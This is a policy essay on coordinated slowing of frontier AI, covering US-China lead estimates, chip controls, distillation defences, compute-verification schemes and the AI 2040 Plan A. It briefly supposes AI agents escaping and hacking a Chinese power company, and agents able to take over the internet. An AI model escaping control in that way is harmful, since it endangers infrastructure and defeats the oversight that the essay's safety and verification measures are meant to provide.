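*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to let embedded evaluators into OpenAI too. Elon Musk also agreed, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give testers more time with each finished model, but it wouldn't delay the next one.

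Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI each feared that if it slowed down alone, the other would take advantage. Investors added to the pressure, and AI shares fell that week. However, WYSO reported that Altman said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

President Trump refused the next day, mainly because of China. On September 14 he added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks instead suspected regulatory capture, according to Garekar. These objections conflict, since the same rules can hardly both bankrupt the leading companies and entrench them. Still, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett expected officials to meet that week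 to discuss next steps, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, and at the end of the month Trump signed the accord on safety controls with six companies.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that competitors who agree to slow down break antitrust law and give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Most of the coordination they allege consists of the executives' public statements on September 12, though Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that they trace the plan back to the July letter. The plaintiffs don't deny that AI is dangerous, and their lawyer warned that it "could kill us all" if profit-making companies settled safety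 among themselves, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies could start without one. The suit makes starting without a waiver riskier, because companies that slow down together may end up in court. A company that slows down alone is legally safe but may lose customers.

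### The second essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, admit embedded evaluators, obey speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace their development more generally. The last two requirements go beyond Amodei's June proposal, which covered only deployment. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and it announced further voluntary steps.

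Amodei still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he supported three bills on chips.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of Amodei's proposal but doubts that it would bind a reluctant company. A developer could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. Embedded evaluators have not received an employee's full access, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Thezvi also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes.

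### How much time a lead gives

Simple arithmetic can test that last point, though only as an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the frontrunner holds back while the laggard keeps racing, as happens in the race model of Roussel and colleagues when one state is ahead.

Measure the lead, L, in months of progress at the leader's full speed. Let p be the pace the leader chooses and r the rival's pace, both as shares of the leader's full pace, so that p = 0.5 means half speed. Every month the leader makes p months of progress and the rival makes r, so the lead shrinks by r − p. It is gone after L/(r − p) months. At full speed, the leader would have needed only p × L/(r − p) months to get as far. The extra time is the difference between the two:

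extra time = L(1 − p)/(r − p)

If a leader is eight months ahead and slows to half speed, a rival moving at the leader's old pace (r = 1) catches up after 16 months. The leader makes eight months' worth of progress in that time, so slowing down has gained it eight extra months. Slowing further gains no more time, because a rival at full pace reaches any given level of AI eight months after an unslowed leader would have, whatever the leader does.

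If something holds the rival to r = 0.7, the lead lasts 40 months. The leader makes 20 months of progress in that time, so it gains 20 months over its normal pace.

These are the extra months from an eight-month lead:

| Rival's pace | Leader at 80% speed | Leader at 50% | Leader at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.7 | No limit; the lead grows | 20 | 13 |
| 0.5 | No limit; the lead grows | No limit; the lead holds | 24 |

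If the rival moves more slowly than the leader could at full pace, the leader gains more time in total by slowing down slightly than by slowing down sharply, though the gain takes longer to accumulate.

With an eight-month lead, the United States cannot gain Amodei's extra year or two if China keeps up the full American pace. At half speed, the United States gains 12 months if China moves at about 83% of the full American pace, and 24 months if China moves at about 67%. His plan therefore depends on slowing China by between a sixth and a third. With a lead of only four months, China's pace would have to be about 67% for the United States to gain 12 months and about 58% for it to gain 24.

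All these figures are for a leader that uses up its whole lead. Amodei says that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice America's lead, which is true only if China slows down at least as much as America does. A government that insists on staying four months ahead can give up only four months of its eight-month lead, which halves every finite number in the table.

The formula also assumes that each country moves at a constant pace. If AI is speeding up AI research, the country with the better models benefits first, and an eight-month lead could be worth more than eight months. A leader that restricts automated research would give up some of that advantage.

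### How large the American lead is

Estimates from 2026 put the US lead over China in AI at about four to nine months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, found in September that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier.

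Much of the difference comes from the choice of test, since CAISI used private tests and Mozilla used public data. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suspects that Chinese developers train their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. Both organisations also have a stake in the result, because Mozilla campaigns for open models and CAISI belongs to a government that wants to be ahead.

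Release dates understate the American lead over China in AI. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of about seven months between American and Chinese public releases. But American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to account for this, putting the lead at about nine months.

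The size of the American lead also depends on the month and the subject. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by mid-September, after several American releases, according to AP's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Even in July, it was significantly worse than the best models at hacking, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In November, the leading American model scored 65 on the same index and the leading Chinese model scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could reach nine months, although the index had changed its tests.

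A small difference in scores can still take months to make up, so Stanford's 2026 AI Index may not contradict the points above, although it seems to. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes the Index's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed", which is based on the best American model's score lead of only 2.7% in March.

The formula depends as much on the trend in the gap as on its size, and the sources disagree about the trend. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. That would make r about 1.4, and the lead would vanish even if American companies never slowed down. CAISI thought in the spring that the gap was widening, which would put r below 1. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that an independent index showed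 the gap holding steady, which would make r about 1. Eight months is a reasonable figure for the lead in late 2026, but these sources don't support a confident estimate of r.

### Restricting chips

China's clearest weakness is computing power. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee in December 2025 that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and chips, and meaningfully lagged only on chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, which reports the estimate, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

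This relationship also suggests that American companies could give up a good deal of computing power without losing their lead. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if it corresponds to 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Halving American computing power would therefore use up about three months of the lead.

The record of the chip controls is mixed. They were more than two years old when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they hadn't kept Chinese companies away from the frontier. One reason is that Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and another is smuggling. According to PBS News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. His testimony does not establish how many reach China.

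In autumn 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware relays reports that data centres in the region then had spare capacity and that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had delayed its releases because it had fewer chips. This is the best recent evidence that controls can lower r. But it covers only one company over a few weeks, and American developers were strengthening their defences against distillation at the same time, so it is hard to tell which measure had the effect.

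Controls may also weaken over time. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips and rewriting its software to run on them. If Chinese factories eventually make enough good chips, r will rise again and Washington will have lost its leverage.

Anthropic sets out an optimistic scenario for 2028 in which policymakers tighten the chip controls and disrupt distillation, and democracies gain a commanding lead. The company puts that lead at 12 to 24 months, according to gu-log (2026), a website that summarised Anthropic's paper. A lead of that size would give Amodei his year or two even if r stayed at 1. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. The lead could also come too late to allow the slowdown Amodei wants, because he fears that agents capable of taking over the internet will arrive within 6 to 12 months of September 2026.

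There is also no agreed lead at which slowing down becomes acceptable. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. They worried about China's electricity supply, engineers and data as well as its models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn that power into AI without the chips. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Qian argues that unless people address the fear itself, "get ahead first" will always be a reason not to regulate. The most direct way to get further ahead is to develop AI faster at home, which Amodei wants to limit.

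### Stopping distillation

Chinese companies have been training their models on the outputs of American ones on a large scale, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with its models that it attributed to Chinese distillation, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September the figure for a single campaign by Alibaba was 151 million. China denies the American accusations.

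The Institute for Progress estimates that China's shortage of computing power should set it back 13 months, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of them. The distillation estimate rests on thin evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments with R1 in 2025. ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following the leader is somewhat larger. A company that is a few months behind can also buy training data more cheaply, read about techniques that others have already tested, or steal secrets. Without these advantages, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

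If Chinese companies progress partly by learning from American models, it is too pessimistic to assume that China would keep going at full pace while America slows down. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to learn from, so the gap between the two might hardly change. Musk's version of a slowdown would have this effect, even though it wouldn't slow American research. American companies would lose some revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese ones.

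In the formula, an end to copying would mostly lengthen the lead. China would slow down as it lost the benefit of following, then continue at the pace its own chips allowed, about 13 months behind. Even with r back at 1, that lead would give the United States about 13 extra months, just enough for the lower end of Amodei's range. The longer lead would take time to appear, because Chinese companies would keep what they have already learned.

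Ending distillation completely looks unlikely. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic has early evidence that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of people trying to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are judging their own defences, and Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around them. Researchers have already trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

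Programming is the hardest area to protect. A customer who uses an American model to write software has to see the code, can see many of the steps the model takes, and can test whether the code works. A Chinese company can train on all of this without the hidden reasoning. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, which is what worries Amodei most.

### Whether controls make China less willing to agree

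Chinese commentators saw the slowdown as one more attempt to contain China. Qi (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes several who thought Amodei and his opponents in Washington wanted the same thing. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies "want others to slow down while they keep running". China Daily, another state newspaper, objected that a global safety framework without China wasn't really global. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against fear-mongering and confrontation.

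They are partly right. Amodei says openly that he wants the largest possible lead over China, and his plan requires Beijing to believe in a danger described by a company that would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. Ma is only guessing when he says that no American company will slow down, but Musk's comments about research give some support to that claim.

The objection to chip controls is that a government that regards safety as a pretext will expect any agreement to lock in its inferior position, and will put more money into its own chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to the belief that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. Beijing could see the controls as a sign that the United States is racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn would provoke China to race too.

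Anthropic, by contrast, expects that a larger lead would give the United States more leverage in talks with Chinese experts about safety. There is some evidence against the strong form of the objection, that chip controls prevent talks altogether. American controls on advanced chips had been in force for almost four years when the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for AI incidents. China also has its own reasons to worry about AI. That month its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that it could threaten the country's political security and help attackers find weaknesses in software. But the hotline agreement doesn't require either side to give anything up. Slowing down would be a much greater concession, and nobody has tested whether China would make it while the United States withholds chips.

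If China agreed to match America's half speed, the lead would last as long as the agreement did. Controls that lower r to 0.7 would gain 20 months but could put such an agreement at risk. Someone who thinks an agreement is very unlikely anyway would find the 20 months worth having. The worst case is controls that leak and leave r near 1, because the United States would gain only about eight months and make China more suspicious.

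## Agreements between rivals

If the United States and China slow down by the same amount, neither gives up any lead it has. To reach such an agreement, one of them has to show that it is serious and offer to slow down if the other does. Each then needs a way to check that the other is complying and a plan for responding if it does not.

### Making a promise believable

A promise to hold back is free to make, so a suspicious rival has little reason to believe it. It may believe a costly signal, an action too expensive to take lightly. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe four kinds:

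| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Publicly vowing to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | Immediately, but it can recover some of the cost later | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes |

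Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean an American promise not to threaten other states' survival with powerful AI, a promise the United States could keep while developing AI at full speed. They worry that a rival might attack first if it expected America to gain an overwhelming advantage.

Sunk and installment costs are poor evidence that a government will keep a promise not to dominate its rivals. A government that secretly plans to dominate them wants to avoid an early attack even more than a peaceful government does, so it would willingly accept the same costs. Tying hands and reducible costs may be better evidence because they can leave a government worse off if it breaks the promise.

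But a large future gain in power weakens those signals too. A $100 billion deposit is large today but might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. A bad reputation also matters less to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. A leader's successor may not feel bound by the promise, and even the leader who made it may change once dominance is within reach. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules for large AI models as soon as he returned to office, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask how long any American promise on AI would last.

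One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force. Patell and Guest concede that Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this now. They also think that if a rival doubts AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a little more reassurance might be enough to stop it from starting a war.

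A promise to slow research is in one respect easier to believe than a promise about how a state will use its power. The latter has to hold after the state becomes much stronger, whereas a slowdown postpones that moment. Slowing down is also a difficult way to feign good intentions, because a government that wanted to dominate would be delaying its own plan. But this only works if the rival can see that the slowdown is real.

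### Offers that depend on the other side

In the 2026 race model, each state would pause if it expected the other to, and a conditional offer suits that trust problem. In the history of nuclear testing, an informal pause collapsed but a conditional offer worked.

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated, without inspections to verify the pause. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests, and the United States followed within two weeks. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In August the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

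The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes with the instruments of the time. Telling them apart would sometimes have required on-site inspections. The United States wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union suspected spying and offered two or three. So the negotiators banned only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. The treaty held, but it did little to slow the arms race, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

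In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested that the United States regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore argues that Washington should also be ready to threaten to slow China's progress, and to give up that threat in return for a mutual deal.

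If Salib is right about China, the American lead is useful mainly as something to trade away. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead partly because it would give Washington more leverage in negotiations. This strategy works only if the government is willing to give up some of the lead.

### Checking a data centre without reading its secrets

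Chips are the easiest part of AI to check, partly because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power and its rough location among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

It is harder to tell what the chips are being used for. An agreement might forbid training new models but allow the use of old ones to answer customers' questions, and the same data centre can do either. An inspector who could read all the data passing through it could tell which was happening, but could also steal the model.

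Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way around this. It relies on hashes, short codes computed from data that change if anyone alters the data. Together with a similar design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, it would work roughly like this:

1. Devices on every data cable into and out of the data centre compute hashes of the traffic. The inspector receives the hashes, which don't reveal the data.
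2. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random and demands the original data.
3. The operator sends the data to a sealed facility with no outside connection. Computers there check that the data match the hashes, then repeat the work to see whether it was what the operator had declared.
4. The inspector learns whether the operator passed, but doesn't see the model.

Checking a small random sample of records can be enough because training involves so much computation. If inspectors examine 1% of the records and a forbidden training run leaves 500 of them, the chance that they examine at least one of those 500 is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

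That would largely answer the objection that inspection exposes secrets, if the equipment works and both sides trust it, but neither is certain yet. Inspectors would still learn where the data centres are and how they are connected, which would help anyone planning sabotage. A device on a cable also cannot find an undeclared data centre. Patell and Guest point out that ruling out hidden AI projects might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country.

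### Why biology is harder to inspect

Inspectors can count chips, but counting germs is nearly pointless because they multiply, and a single vial is enough to start production. The equipment also has ordinary uses, so a fermenter that makes vaccine one month could make a weapon the next. High-containment laboratories are fairly easy to find, but a government willing to endanger its workers could do without one.

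Around 1999 the US Defense Department ran a secret project, called Bacchus, to test how easy it would be to hide a germ factory. Its staff bought commercial equipment without attracting attention, built a small plant in Nevada and made harmless bacteria similar to anthrax.

Determined inspectors can still uncover a secret biological weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors could go almost anywhere in Iraq. They discovered that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995, after four years of inspections. But Iraq had to accept this scrutiny because it had lost a war, and no country is likely to volunteer for it.

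The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each block an investigation. Members also agreed to exchange information every year about their laboratories and defensive research, but only about half do.

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to verify compliance. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other sites. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random and could have investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it wouldn't detect cheating and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. The negotiations collapsed,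 and members have not agreed on a binding verification system since.

The American objection to random visits had some basis. A visit to a vaccine plant proves little about what the staff did last month, and drug companies had real secrets to protect. But random visits can be useful without proving innocence, because they make a programme harder to hide and give governments a routine way to ask awkward questions.

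In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. He gave few details. Software could search purchases, publications and satellite images for suspicious patterns, but someone would still have to visit the laboratories it flagged.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown in AI is *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. Its year-by-year scenario, called Plan A, has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and calls it the least bad plan it knows of.

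*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which each country first declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world stops training new models. Training resumes after long negotiations, on the condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which the targets are data centres.

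The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but isn't listed as an author, explains the controls in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Washington and Beijing would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that each other's auditors could inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

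Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at about the level of the most brilliant people, and use models at that level to work out how to control anything smarter.

Alexander thinks going too slowly would also be dangerous, because agreements don't last. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. He therefore wants the two countries to finish what they need to do within a decade or two.

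China's reasons for agreeing are easier to explain than America's. China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would give up its lead, which the scenario makes possible by assuming that America makes only good decisions. That assumption is a fair way to work out what a good policy would look like, but it doesn't show whether an American government would adopt it.

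The monitoring technology may also come too late. Amodei feared in September that dangerous AI agents could arrive within 6 to 12 months. The technology would take longer than that to be ready, even if work had started that day. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, but they still want the government to speed up work on verification. That seems right, since building the equipment doesn't commit anyone to using it.

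### When the prize for cheating is large

Cheating pays more as AI gets more powerful. Let G be what a state gains by cheating successfully, P what it loses if the other side catches it in time, and q the chance of that happening. Cheating is a bad bet on average if qP is greater than (1 − q)G, which means that q has to be greater than:

G/(G + P)

If a state's gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheats to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they need to catch more than 90%, and if it is 99 times, more than 99%. For dangerous virus research, the gain to a state is usually small. If it were a ninth of the penalty, just over a 10% chance of detection would be enough.

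AI is therefore easier to inspect than biology, but an agreement on AI would need much better inspection. Weak checks might be enough for an agreement on dangerous virus research, though the Soviet violation shows that officials can badly want a weapon even when their country has little need for it.

Inspectors also have some time to find a secret AI project, because training on a small number of hidden chips would be slow. Suppose China hid the 1.5% of its chips that Plan A's searchers might miss, and used them to train a system that would take a year to train on all its chips. If algorithms didn't improve, training would take 67 years. It would take about nine years if better algorithms doubled what each chip could achieve every two years, and five and a half if they doubled it every year.

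Alexander reports an estimate that it would take more than a decade before a secret AI project could give China a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects and says that team members had different intuitions. The plan also makes secret projects more dangerous, because they could use all the algorithms that it requires honest companies to publish. The team hopes to limit this by improving models mainly with more chips instead of better algorithms.

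If one side catches the other cheating, the obvious response is to resume development at full speed. That may be a weak punishment, because the cheat was planning to race anyway and has a head start. Trade penalties and the loss of any chips held abroad would add to it. Destroying the cheat's data centres would be a much stronger punishment, but it could start a war, so the cheat might not believe the threat.

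False alarms could also wreck an agreement. If each inspection had a 1% chance of wrongly indicating a violation, 100 inspections would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The two governments would need a way to investigate alarms before either retaliated.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk, and to keep people in charge of some military decisions. They have not agreed to slow down.

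In November 2024 Biden and Xi pledged to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* calls the statement terse but striking, because many people had expected the rivalry to push AI towards a role in nuclear launch decisions. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

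The incident hotline followed in September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "bilateral communication channel". A hotline could help if an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company. Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident, and Beijing might believe it, but someone in Washington would have to admit the failure quickly. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

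Treasury Secretary Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest but useful step, because two governments can't agree on a limit to dangerous capabilities unless they measure those capabilities in similar ways.

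Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This limits how they use AI but not how they develop it, and Bessent insisted that it had nothing to do with competition. It would be very hard to check, since an outsider can't see whether a person or a program chose a target.

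| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Would it slow research? |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | Agreed | No |
| Incident hotline | Agreed; few details public | No |
| Humans involved in major military actions | Agreed, according to Bessent | No |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | No |
| Shared limits on the pace of AI | Proposed by Amodei | Yes |
| Joint pause, with chip tracking and inspections | Proposed in Plan A | Yes |

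In September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he acknowledged that AI had some bad elements but rejected any global regulation that could restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

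Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That could mean little, since almost any government would say it. Khaleej Times reported that Xi had also called for human control of AI in September, although Trump claimed before that summit that China, like him, wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

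Nothing Trump or Xi has said shows whether China would accept inspectors or stop training models. The easiest way to find out would be for Washington to make a conditional offer, which it hasn't done. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier AI to slow down. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But other countries can affect what the United States and China do.

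Countries other than the United States and China can set conditions for selling AI in their markets. The EU can already do this to both American and Chinese companies, so its rules give neither country an advantage over the other. A small country has less leverage, because a developer can choose not to sell there, but a group of small countries with the same rules would be harder to ignore. Market rules have little effect on a model that a company uses only internally.

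Third countries can also test models. Washington and Beijing might each accept a tester from a third country more readily than one from the rival's government, although Britain's institute still depends on American companies for access to American models. A country that both sides trusted could host the sealed facilities for checking data, or the chips in Patell and Guest's scheme.

A few countries make things that AI developers depend on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. In principle, their governments could insist that buyers let inspectors track the chips. Alexander doubts that these countries have much independence, and describes them as client states that the great powers control tightly. The Netherlands did restrict ASML's sales to China under American pressure, which supports his view.

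Countries are forming coalitions on AI, partly around the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment wants democracies to work together on computing power. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, according to Asia Times (2026). If each group adopts its own rules and tests, a later agreement between the United States and China could be harder to write.

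The Australia Group is an older example, from biology, of what smaller countries can do. Australia brought the group together in 1985 to coordinate export controls, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made with imported ingredients. It now has 42 member countries plus the EU, with common lists that cover dangerous pathogens and equipment such as large fermenters. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, so that the buyer can't simply try another member. The group has no treaty and no inspectors, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it.
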